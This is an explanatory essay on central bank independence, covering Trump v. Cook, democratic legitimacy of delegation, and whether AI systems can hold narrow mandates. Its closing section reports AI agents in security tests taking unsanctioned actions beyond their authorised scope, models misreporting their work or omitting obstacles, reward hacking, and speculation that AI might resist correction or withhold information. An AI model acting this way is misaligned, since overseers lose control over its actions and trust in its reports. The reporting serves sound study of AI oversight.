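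The Supreme Court didn't fully define "cause", but it found the government's reading too lenient and Cook's too strict. Cook wanted to limit the term to causes that other statutes list, such as neglect of duty. The majority called for "a substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges must ask whether the charge really implies that the governor is unfit or whether the president merely wants a "more congenial" replacement. Private conduct from before a governor took office might meet this test.

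The majority decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. At a minimum, he owed her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The government argued that his social media post, "Cook must resign, now!!!", was sufficient notice, but Roberts disagreed. He didn't require a trial or even a meeting, and he accepted that an exchange of documents could be enough.

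The ruling therefore leaves open the central questions of whether Cook committed fraud and whether the allegations, if true, would be cause for removal. The justices didn't have the mortgage documents. A footnote adds that the president may try again to remove Cook after following the proper procedure, and that she may then go back to court.

### The exception to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) summarises the six-to-three decision, which overruled a 1935 precedent. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president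 must be able to control it.

The Fed also exercises what looks like executive power when it supervises banks. The majority in *Cook* relied on history to explain why the Fed is different. The founders had protected the First Bank of the United States from presidential control in 1791, and in the majority's view the Fed continues that tradition. The government hadn't challenged the constitutionality of the Fed's protection, but Justice Clarence Thomas had in his dissent, and the majority decided to settle the question.

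The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) recounts that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the Fed's status deserved more than a few paragraphs. Her criticism is fair. The exception is safe for now, but it depends on a historical analogy and a single vote.

In another footnote, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed further regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. This limit matters because central banks have acquired wide mandates since 2008. A Fed with a much broader job might lose some of its constitutional protection, so legislators who want to keep it independent now have a legal as well as a political reason to keep its mandate narrow.

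### The second attempt to remove Cook

Trump soon tried again to fire Cook. In early August a White House aide wrote to her that the president was considering her removal and gave her until 26 August to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026). Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, has said that her main home was in Michigan, that she had described the Atlanta flat to the same lender as a holiday home, and that the conflicting entry was isolated.

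In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the case and report on whether there was cause to remove Cook from the Fed. Its three members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, and two other administration officials. The Supreme Court's opinion mentions a body of the same name that President Taft convened before dismissing officials more than a century ago. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reported plans for a closed four-hour hearing on 5 November, which the White House later moved to 14 December.

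Cook's lawyers at first welcomed a fair hearing. On 17 November they released a letter in which Lowell said Cook would not attend and called the panel a façade for a decision the president had already made (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* described the refusal as conditional. The White House had already warned that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away. Meanwhile, lawyers for both sides asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

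The hearing may satisfy the Supreme Court's procedural test, which is easy to meet. The invitation gives Cook a hearing date and a list of charges, much more than a social media post did. The panel's lack of independence may matter more at the next stage. If Trump dismisses her, a court will have to decide whether the mortgages are the real reason, and Trump's repeated demands for lower interest rates will be part of the evidence.

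### When the power to punish becomes the power to command

A president may dismiss a central bank governor for suspected dishonesty, to get a different interest rate, or for both reasons. Outsiders see the same act in every case. A legislature can't solve this by abolishing dismissal, because a governor whom nobody could remove would not have to fear consequences for corruption or neglect.

The law can at least stop people who want a different decision from judging the charge against an official. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the ECB's executive board, and only at the request of the ECB's own governing bodies. The same court can review the dismissal of a euro country's central bank governor. In 2019 it annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, because Latvia hadn't produced enough evidence that he was corrupt. He served out his term, and in December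 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery. He appealed. Strong protection from politicians can keep an official in office who should have left, and a legislature has to decide how often it will accept that.

An override changes the policy but leaves the official in post. A British chancellor who wanted lower rates in a crisis could openly order them for up to three months, without having to search an official's mortgage records for grounds for dismissal. An override is probably better than dismissal for settling a real disagreement about policy, provided that parliament has to approve it and it expires soon. Without those limits, it would give the government back the control over interest rates that delegation was meant to remove.

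Even hearings can be used to pressure officials. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the Justice Department tried earlier that year to investigate Powell, then the Fed's chair, over brief testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case. Officials who know that an answer to a senator could lead to a criminal investigation have a reason to say as little as possible, which would make hearings less useful to Congress.

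The threat of dismissal can influence governors even if nobody is dismissed. Roberts warned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext, governors would think about that threat when they decided "what to say and how to vote". Disclosure wouldn't reveal the problem, because a governor who voted for lower rates out of fear would publish a respectable economic reason. Cook doesn't seem to have given in, since she voted for a higher rate on 28 October, when the White House inquiry was already under way. But a court order protected her job, and colleagues without one may have felt more pressure to comply.

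## Whether independent central banks are democratically legitimate

The rules that stop a president from dismissing a central bank governor over interest rates also keep the governor out of reach of the people who elected the president. Defenders of independence think this is compatible with democracy, and their usual argument has four premises:

- Elected legislators chose the central bank's goal.
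- Nearly everyone shares that goal.
- The choices left to the central bank are technical.
- The legislature can take the power back.

If all four are true, central bankers only carry out what the voters' representatives decided, much as a surgeon carries out an operation the patient has agreed to.

### Did voters choose the goal, and do they share it?

Legislators did choose the goals, but often long ago or as part of a much larger package. No American under 68 was old enough to vote for the Congress that wrote the Fed's present goals in 1977. In the euro area, defenders point out that 15 governments approved the treaty and 15 parliaments ratified it. Buiter (1999), in *Alice in Euroland*, replied that this was a take-it-or-leave-it vote on an almost encyclopaedic document. He would have voted for it himself, though he thought it needed major changes. Ratification is therefore weak evidence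 that voters wanted this particular central bank.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues more convincingly that the goal is widely shared. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation or more financial crises, whereas opinion on environmental policy is badly split. That seems right, but people who agree that 10% inflation is bad can still disagree about whether 2% or 4% is better.

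Unexpected inflation helps people who owe money at fixed interest rates and hurts their lenders. Suppose a family owes $200,000 and pays only the interest. If prices and wages rise by 4% a year for five years instead of the expected 2%, the debt ends up worth about $17,000 less in today's money than it would have been at 2%. Bringing inflation back down helps savers, but some workers lose their jobs.

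The economist Joseph Stiglitz has criticised independence on these grounds since the 1990s. Van 't Klooster counts him among the critics who think it quietly puts the financial industry's interest in low inflation ahead of growth and employment. Riles (2018), in *Financial Citizenship*, quotes Adam Posen as saying that independence sounds in some ways like "a right wing coup", and that in many ways it was one, although economists presented it as making everyone better off.

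Riles thought that curbing inflation was no longer an adequate reason for independence in rich countries, because they had almost no inflation. The price rises of 2021 to 2023 made that part of her argument outdated. Stiglitz's complaint has lasted better, because it concerns how many jobs a country should give up to get from moderate to low inflation, and voters have no settled view on that.

### Are the remaining choices technical?

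This premise is the weakest, since a 2% inflation target doesn't determine how quickly a central bank should reach it or which bonds it should buy. Central bankers still rely on the premise. In 2016, when senators wanted Congress to review the Fed's rate decisions, Ben Bernanke answered that Congress was badly suited to decisions of such a "technical and time-sensitive nature".

Riles thinks this answer does harm. Central bankers have always had to negotiate with finance ministries and legislators, and they work very closely with them in a crisis. If central bankers have told the public that they are separate from politics, people who discover otherwise feel betrayed, and politicians can exploit the contradiction.

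She also objects to central banks' closeness to financial firms. At the time of the 2008 crisis, the chairman of the New York Fed's board held a seat reserved for the public interest while sitting on the board of Goldman Sachs. Lawrence Summers, who opposed more congressional control of the Fed, called this indefensible. The New York Fed's directors don't set interest rates, but they help choose its president, who votes on rates. Summers also acknowledged that this is hard to fix, because the people who understand finance best have usually worked in it.

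Riles would replace the ideal of independence with interdependence, in which legitimacy comes from principled collaboration with other institutions and the public. This is a more accurate description of how central banks work than the technical account. But it doesn't settle who decides when the collaborators disagree, and Stiglitz would strongly oppose more collaboration with financial firms.

### Can the legislature take the power back?

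Congress could end the Fed's independence with an ordinary law, and Parliament could do the same in Britain. In the euro area, a single government could block the necessary treaty change.

Voters can sometimes get a new policy without a new law. In Japan's 2012 election campaign, Shinzo Abe promised to make the central bank try unconventional policies. He won, and later appointed a governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, to carry them out. Inflation didn't reach 2% within two years as planned, but Abe's party kept winning elections. His disregard for independence dismayed many central bankers, but anyone who defends independence on the grounds that elected politicians can take back control should accept that they will sometimes try.

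Milton Friedman doubted that voters would know when to do so. In a 1962 essay he objected to giving a few people so much power that even their excusable mistakes could harm a whole country. He also thought independence blurs responsibility, because the government and the central bank can each blame the other. Van 't Klooster recounts that Friedman read every annual report the Fed had published since 1913. He found that the Fed described monetary policy as very powerful in good years and credited its own skill, but in depressions described it as one limited tool among many, which it had used skilfully to avert disaster.

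Van 't Klooster sees the same shifting of blame after 2008. Central bankers said they had to buy bonds because governments wouldn't spend more, while politicians blamed central banks for the side effects. Friedman's remedy was a fixed rule for money growth, which would have worked badly once the demand for money became unstable. His diagnosis has held up better, though published votes and an inflation target have made it harder for a central bank to claim responsibility only in good years.

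Leah Downey, a political theorist, thinks a legislature's power to take back control is worth little if it never uses it. One chapter of her book *Our Money* (2024) is titled "A Legislature Disempowers Itself". According to Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, she argues that a state can employ experts without being ruled by them, provided the legislature regularly shows its power over policy. She calls this iterative governance, and judges that the economic benefits of independence don't outweigh its harm to democracy. New Books Network's *Leah Downey, "Our Money"* adds the practical argument that leaving monetary policy to insulated experts has fuelled the popular rejection of expertise.

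Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, replies that every developed country has moved towards central bank independence for a reason, and that Downey hasn't proven the case for reversing this trend. The trend alone is poor evidence of democratic consent, since the Maastricht Treaty and the International Monetary Fund pushed some countries to adopt independence. Hughes, in *Banking on Democracy*, argues that the Fed's governance could improve but isn't fundamentally undemocratic.

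Downey's proposal conflicts with the main economic reason for delegating. Voters control policy only if their representatives can quickly take back control of it, but a promise of low inflation isn't believable if the government can do that. An ECB speaker conceded in March 2000 that democratic control and effective policy partly conflict.

The conflict is smaller if the legislature reviews the mandate on a fixed schedule and leaves interest rates to the central bank. If parliament voted on the inflation target every five years, and any change took effect after two years, the delay Kydland and Prescott proposed for new rules, most workers and firms could adjust their contracts first. Buyers of 30-year bonds couldn't, so they would demand somewhat higher interest in case a future parliament raised the target. That extra interest seems worth paying to let each generation of voters decide on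 the target.

### When delegation is permissible

In 1964 the economist Paul Samuelson told Congress that American life had no place for a central bank answerable only to its own discretion. Van 't Klooster uses "Samuelson's principle" to mean that elected governments must be able to reverse any decision by unelected experts. He rejects the principle partly because elected officials are too few to make every political choice, and partly because it would also rule out independent competition authorities and financial regulators. His main objection is that it would prevent voters who want an independent central bank from having one.

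He starts instead from a presumption that economic policy belongs to elected governments. Elections give them a mandate to act when people disagree, parties bring them information from many parts of society, and the next election forces them to consider citizens' interests. A government may still delegate monetary policy if it can justify two claims:

- **What it gives up.** The government has to identify the policies that delegation puts out of its reach, and which of them it would otherwise have pursued. Van 't Klooster calls this the loss of economic sovereignty.
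- **What it gains.** It has to explain what good monetary policy is and why the central bank will provide more of it. Better results count, and so do more open reasoning and clearer accountability.

The gain must outweigh the loss, and van 't Klooster admits that there is no simple rule for comparing them.

Before 2008, defenders of independence could say that the government gave up little power, because an interest rate is too blunt a tool to favour a particular company or region. A central bank that buys company bonds can favour particular companies, so the government gives up more. There is also less reason to expect independence to improve these decisions, since central bankers have no special training for them. Van 't Klooster concludes that independence needs reform, which could mean adding goals to the mandate and ranking them, giving governments more say over tools, or recruiting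 central bankers from a wider range of careers.

The elected government applies his test, which is awkward because a government facing an election might conclude that independence has become too great a sacrifice just when it wants to inflate. Requiring the government to make its case in the legislature helps, because that takes time and lets opponents point out the motive.

Van 't Klooster also asks why critics single out central bankers. Nobody elects commercial bankers either, though their banks create new money whenever they make loans, and their decisions about who gets a mortgage can change people's lives. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a family that one bank turns down can try another, but it can't choose a different central bank.

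### Tucker's checklist

Van 't Klooster counts expertise among the good reasons to delegate. Tucker doesn't, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. He favors delegating when a promise is valuable but politicians would struggle to keep it. But many government promises fit that description, including a promise of low taxes on savings, and nobody concludes that an independent agency should set taxes. Tucker's explanation is that voters don't want unelected officials to make big choices about distribution or basic values.

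He turned this into seven conditions in his book *Unelected Power* (2018), and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the list. All seven must hold, and the legislature should delegate only after a wide public debate. For central banks today, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | Large bond purchases | Financial stability |
|---|---|---|---|
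| The goal can be specified | Yes for inflation, loosely for employment | Yes if the aim is inflation, less so if it is calm markets | There is no agreed measure |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes for avoiding high inflation | Yes for avoiding high inflation or a slump | Yes, though memories of crises fade |
| Politicians would struggle to commit themselves | Probably | Probably, since they gain from cheap borrowing | Yes, especially in a boom |
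| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess them | Mostly | Less certain | Less certain |
| The agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or values | Doubtful after a bad supply shock | Doubtful, and no if it picks companies | Doubtful |
| The legislature can oversee both the agency and the system | Yes, with enough expert staff | Partly | Hard, because much information about banks is confidential |
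| Public esteem can tie officials to the goal | Probably | Probably | Less so, because success is invisible |

Setting interest rates does fairly well against the list, but the newer tasks don't. When Money and Banking applied the list to the Fed in 2018, it still found the case for independence compelling, but argued that emergency lending and unconventional tools had sharply increased the threats to the Fed's legitimacy. It called for tighter limits on the tools with the largest distributional effects.

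The condition about distribution is the hardest to apply. Every rate change moves money between borrowers and savers, so a ban on distributional effects would rule out monetary policy. Tucker's narrower rule forbids only big distributional choices. One test for such a choice is whether the central bank could have reached its goal equally well with other winners and losers. A committee that buys company bonds can choose which borrowers gain, while a committee with only one interest rate to set can't.

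Tucker thinks central banks should not steer credit at all, so by his rule the ECB was wrong to tilt its bond purchases towards companies with lower emissions, even if the cause was good. Van 't Klooster would let elected governments set the environmental priorities. Either approach would be more legitimate than leaving the choice to the ECB. The simplest way to follow Tucker's rule is to buy only government bonds, but in the euro area the ECB would still have to decide how much of each country's debt to buy.

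Van 't Klooster criticises Tucker for treating monetary policy as a technical matter, but their views are closer than this criticism suggests. Tucker accepts that there is no neat line between politics and administration, and that only politics can decide where to draw it. They disagree about what to do when a central bank faces a political choice. Tucker would mostly take the choice away from the bank, while van 't Klooster would let the bank make it if the government can justify that arrangement.

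Tucker's list also comes with design rules, and each central bank breaks some of them. If a central bank has several goals, they should be clearly ranked, but the Fed's are not. No single politician should be able to fill a committee with allies. The US Senate's power to reject nominees helps prevent this, but a British chancellor appoints the outside members of the MPC without needing Parliament's approval. Tucker also wants central bankers to consult elected representatives before using legal powers in ways that legislators never imagined. The Bank of England's exchange of letters with the chancellor in 2009 fits that rule quite well.

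### Should the ECB publish its votes?

In 1999, a few months after the euro began, Willem Buiter and Otmar Issing disagreed in public about what accountability requires of central banks. Buiter sat on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which published its votes. Issing sat on the ECB's Governing Council, which had decided to publish neither votes nor minutes.

Issing had argued in a speech that accountability depends most on whether the ECB delivers stable prices. Buiter compared this view, which ECB president Wim Duisenberg shared, to a household where the father brings home the bacon and nobody may ask where he got it. He thought that citizens are entitled to see how officials reach decisions, and that officials should have to justify each secret. He also objected that the ECB had no record to judge, because it had been setting rates for just over two months. Issing came close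 to conceding this in October, when he said in a speech, *The monetary policy of the ECB* (1999), that it was too early to judge the euro's success.

Issing argued that publishing votes would invite governments to press their own country's central bank governor. Buiter thought this was backwards. Seventeen council members and their staff would know how everyone had voted, so governments would hear within minutes. Secrecy would keep the votes only from parliaments and the public, and a governor who gave in to pressure at home would never have to defend doing so. Buiter borrowed a distinction from contract theory, in which information is observable if the people involved know it and verifiable if an outside judge can establish it. Under the ECB's rules, votes were observable to the governments that might apply pressure but not verifiable by the European Parliament. By February 1999, the Belgian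 governor had leaked some of the votes.

Buiter favoured publishing minutes without names, because members who expected to see their words in print would read out prepared statements and have the real discussion elsewhere. Issing replied in June. *The Eurosystem: Transparent and Accountable or Willem in Euroland* (1999) argued that policymakers have to filter and structure information and interpret it within a coherent framework. That is a fair warning against simply publishing more, though a short summary of the arguments on each side would also structure information.

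Buiter was right that the ECB should publish minutes, and it has published accounts of its meetings since 2015. His case for publishing named votes is weaker in the euro area than in Britain. Knowing how someone voted is most useful to those who can reward or punish them, and the European Parliament can't dismiss or reappoint anyone on the ECB's Governing Council. National authorities often can reappoint their own governor, so named votes would help them most. The ECB could publish the number of votes on each side immediately and the names several years later. This would show how much the council disagreed and make it harder to punish a governor for a recent vote.

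### Legitimacy from results and from procedure

Issing and Duisenberg judged a central bank's legitimacy by its results, so it deserves its power if it keeps prices stable. Buiter judged it by procedure, by whether the right people granted the power and can see and question how officials use it. Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, call the first standard output legitimacy and the second input legitimacy. A good record is evidence of competence, but it supports a right to decide only if people would accept being governed on that basis.

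The Bank of England's governor now defends its legitimacy mainly on procedural grounds. In *The institutional form of independent central banks*, a speech given on 4 September, Bailey (2026) said that time inconsistency explains why governments delegated monetary policy but doesn't fully explain why society should trust an independent institution. He cited Montesquieu, who thought that parliaments and courts could restrain a king because their standing in society didn't come from him. Central banks have no such independent standing, and expertise alone wouldn't be enough to make them legitimate. Bailey therefore bases the Bank's legitimacy on Parliament, which sets its objectives and powers and can change them, and on the Bank's duty to answer to the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

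Bailey also calls stable money a public good that everyone shares, unlike the competing interests that elections sort out. He concedes that monetary policy and especially financial regulation affect some groups more than others, but says that the purpose isn't to favour any of them. This is true of the goal but less so of the methods, because people who all benefit from stable money can still reasonably disagree about who should bear the burden of achieving it.

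He mentions that critics accuse central banks both of being too close to finance and of regulating it too heavily, but he says this doesn't prove central banks right. He is defending his own institution, and his argument fits it unusually well because elected politicians set both its goal and its inflation target. The argument fits the ECB less well because the ECB chose its own target.

Bailey's procedural defence answers Samuelson well and meets much of what Buiter wanted. It answers Downey only if Parliament actually debates the mandate, since her complaint is about powers that exist only on paper. It does little to answer Stiglitz or Riles, because a legislature can follow every proper step and still create an institution that favours lenders. To answer them, a central bank would have to show from its results that low inflation hasn't come at workers' expense.

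Results also matter to Friedman, who feared the damage a few people's mistakes could do, but a good record can't fully satisfy him because the next committee may be worse. A central bank that relies on results alone has little defence when they are bad. In late 2022, when British inflation was 11%, the Bank of England could hardly point to its record, but it could still say that Parliament had given it the job and could take it away.

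In financial stability, by contrast, even good results are hard to recognise, so a regulator's legitimacy has to rest almost entirely on procedure. Yet oversight is hardest in this field, because mandates are vague and information about banks is confidential.

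## Whether an AI system can be given a narrow mandate

A legislature can hand interest rates to people who know more than it does because the job meets five conditions reasonably well:

- The goal is measurable.
- Outsiders can see failure while there is still time to act on it.
- The agent has few tools.
- The agent stays within its powers.
- The public can tolerate the choices that the mandate leaves open.

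Even central banks meet some of these only in part. How well an AI system could meet them depends on the job. Rough answers for three jobs follow, in order of difficulty.

| | Setting the policy rate | Advising on a health budget | Carrying out open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Yes | Only in part | Varies with the task |
| Failure visible in time | After a year or more | Often after decades | Sometimes within minutes, sometimes never |
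| Few tools | One number | Recommendations only | Any software or website within reach |
| Stays within its powers | Easy to enforce | Easy on paper | Unreliable in 2026 tests |
| Tolerable choices in the gaps | Mostly | Only if legislators make the main ones | Hard to predict |

### A model that sets the policy rate

Suppose a legislature let a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and follow written instructions, set the policy rate. The law would require it to keep inflation at 2%. The model would receive the same data the committee now receives and return only the rate.

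Researchers have built simulations that come fairly close to this. In *MiniFed*, Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) had language models play the members of the FOMC. In a much larger test, *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) gave twelve copies of a model the biographies and known views of the real members, along with the economic data available at the time. The simulated members discussed the economy and then interest rates before voting on the chair's proposal.

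Over 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, the simulated committee missed the Fed's actual rate by 0.083 percentage points on average. It correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change 91% of the time, compared with 66% for always predicting no change. The model could recall 97% of the decisions when asked directly, but memorization does not seem to explain its accuracy, because its average error was about the same at the 22 meetings held after its training data ended.

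Other simulations have had mixed results. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for meetings in 2023 and 2024. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) reports a score of 0.48 for 60 meetings since 2000, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The two papers use different measures and meetings, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that performance depends a good deal on how the simulation is designed.

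All these tests measure agreement with the Fed, which is different from setting rates well. A perfect imitator would have kept rates near zero throughout 2021, as the Fed did. Kazinnik and Sinclair also reset their simulation to the Fed's actual rate before each meeting, so the simulation's mistakes could not build up.

The simulated committee was least accurate when the Fed changed rates the most, so a system like this would be least reliable at the most important meetings. In March 2020 the Fed made an emergency cut of one percentage point, and the simulation's rate was about two-thirds of a point above the new rate. In 2022 the simulation tended towards half-point rises when the Fed was raising rates by three-quarters of a point.

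VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* argues that a model can learn from past and simulated events, but financial crises tend to start in places nobody was monitoring. The column acknowledges that human officials miss those too. It raises more concern about using AI to manage crises and protect the financial system than about using it for monetary policy, where it expects AI to give the committee better data and forecasts.

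*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) argues that AI suits routine regulation because the work has ample data, short time horizons, clear objectives and repeated decisions. Setting rates has a clear objective, but the horizon is long and the Fed changed its rate at only 74 of those 218 meetings. Protecting the whole financial system is harder still, because crises are rare and the system has opponents. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that private firms can use AI to find ways around the rules. A supervisor has to watch everything to stop a firm that needs only one loophole.

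It would be easy to keep a rate-setting model within its powers. The legislature could allow it only to send one number to an official, who would check that the number was within a permitted range. Choosing the range would be harder, because a limit of half a point per meeting would have blocked the Fed's larger moves in 2020 and 2022.

A 2% target also leaves the model to decide how quickly to reach it. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a rate-setting committee in a scenario where unemployment rises to 5.4% while inflation stays above 3%. With simulated versions of its actual members, the committee cut rates by 0.66 percentage points by the end of the year. When four of the twelve were replaced with former officials known for disliking inflation, it raised rates by 0.43 points. With four who worried more about jobs, it cut rates by 1.24 points. These differences were far larger than the effect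 of changing the committee's formal mandate.

For an AI system, the equivalent of appointing different members is training it differently or changing its instructions. A legislature could use this by stating how much weight the system should put on output, which is λ in the earlier sections. Politicians might prefer not to specify a number, but if they don't, the engineers will in effect choose one, perhaps without noticing.

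Software would not automatically be free of political pressure either. When Kazinnik and Sinclair told every simulated member that the president was publicly demanding a cut of one percentage point, the final rate fell by about a tenth of a point, although the demand contained no economic information. A demand for a rise had a similar effect in the other direction. These models were imitating people, so a system built for another purpose might react less.

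The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said that AI should not replace humans in setting interest rates, according to BusinessLIVE's *Central banks ‘must prepare for profound impact of AI’* (2024). The best argument for this is that humans might lose the ability to take the decision back. VoxEU's column predicts that central banks will trust AI more as it proves useful and will prepare less for doing without it, until switching it off becomes dangerous. After ten years, there might be few people left with any experience of setting rates. A legislature could keep a human committee practised by having it publish its own decision next to the model's, though this would give up much of the saving from using AI.

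### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists would call a 2% target with no deadline an incomplete contract, because it doesn't specify what to do in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. They focus on reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour while it learns. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

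| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | Designers overlook possible side effects |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Designing a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court can't verify some outcomes | Engineers don't know how to train for some outcomes |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | Designers expect to revise the reward |
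| The parties leave disputes to a court | Designers leave gaps for someone else to fill |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them. Designers try to build an AI system that shares their interests, whereas a human agent already has their own. But if the reward differs from what the designers wanted, the system will pursue the reward, creating a conflict of interest like the one that can arise with a human agent.

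The power to revise the terms may also weaken as AI systems become more capable. A person who has signed a contract can demand payment for accepting a new one. A sufficiently powerful AI system might resist changes to its reward, or withhold information from its designers to prevent them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their argument speculative. One possible remedy is to make the system uncertain about what people want, so that their corrections give it useful information.

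### An adviser on the health budget

A narrow goal is much harder to write for an AI system that advises a legislature on dividing a health budget than for a central bank that sets interest rates. The advisory role still seems safer, since the legislature keeps the decision. Suppose £10 million would buy either 1,000 extra years of healthy life for people with heart disease or 400 for children with a rare illness. A system that maximises total years of healthy life would choose the heart patients. Legislators who agree with every forecast might still prefer the children, because they have had so little healthy life. Central banks also make value judgements, such as how quickly to return inflation to target, but in dividing a health budget these judgements make up most of the job.

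Rewarding only the measurable part of a goal can make the results worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which teachers are paid according to their pupils' test scores. The teachers would spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary could be better. An AI adviser rewarded for reducing deaths and waiting times might likewise recommend taking money from dementia care, where much of the benefit is comfort and company.

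The difficulty of choosing a good target is a serious objection to copying the central bank model for an AI adviser in health. An inflation target is close to what the public wants from monetary policy, but a precise health target may lead the adviser to neglect whatever the target leaves out, and the better the adviser is at meeting the target, the worse this neglect will be. Health results also come slowly. A cut in spending on smoking prevention saves money next year, but most of the resulting cancers would appear decades later.

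The adviser can only make recommendations, but that may be enough to control the budget. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice in practice. Legislators who can't judge a recommendation have only formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent also puts less effort into learning if a well-informed principal may overrule it, so a principal can sometimes gain by staying ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system that expects to be overruled may have an incentive to withhold the information needed to overrule it.

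A narrower job would suit the adviser better. The legislature could ask it to predict the effects of several budgets with different priorities, then make the choice itself. Outsiders could check some of the predictions, such as next year's waiting times, and the adviser would not have to defend a preferred budget. It could still mislead legislators by leaving out a good option, so they should be able to add their own.

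### A general agent with open tasks

Developers now sell AI agents, which use software and websites to carry out tasks without a person approving each step. The same agent may book a flight and later rewrite a company's database. Each request sets a new goal, so there is no single mandate to enforce, and people have to rely on the agent to recognise what users leave unsaid.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A worker paid by the box would walk around it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases, but courts and customs supply an implied term against breaking things, and a worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that AI systems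 will need a way to consult outside norms.

In 2018, the obvious problem was that a robot had no information about norms such as not breaking a vase. Language models have since been trained on a great deal of text about such norms, but recent tests suggest that this isn't enough to make them comply.

In a 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, asked agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to break into a simulated computer network. AISI told them which systems they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, the agents took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in, and AISI identified the missing instruction as a possible cause. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". The missing instruction only partly excuses this behaviour, since a person hired to test one company's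 security would not assume they had permission to attack others.

Tests of whether OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, stays within its authorisation produced conflicting results. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. AISI found the opposite trend in simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others use. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports.

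Both results could be right. OpenAI based its test on a summer incident in which hundreds of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security exercise. A model can improve on a known problem without improving elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. AISI ran its test without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have detected that the targets weren't real.

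Still, AISI found that Astra sometimes recognised an action as outside its permitted scope and did it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. It sometimes continued even when the instructions closed this gap in the contract by stating that anything not listed was off limits. A clearer mandate therefore helps only if the agent treats it as binding.

OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and didn't always tell users accurately what it had done. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency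 to give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying in scope.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. According to OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people want. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is a problem for anyone relying on those reports.

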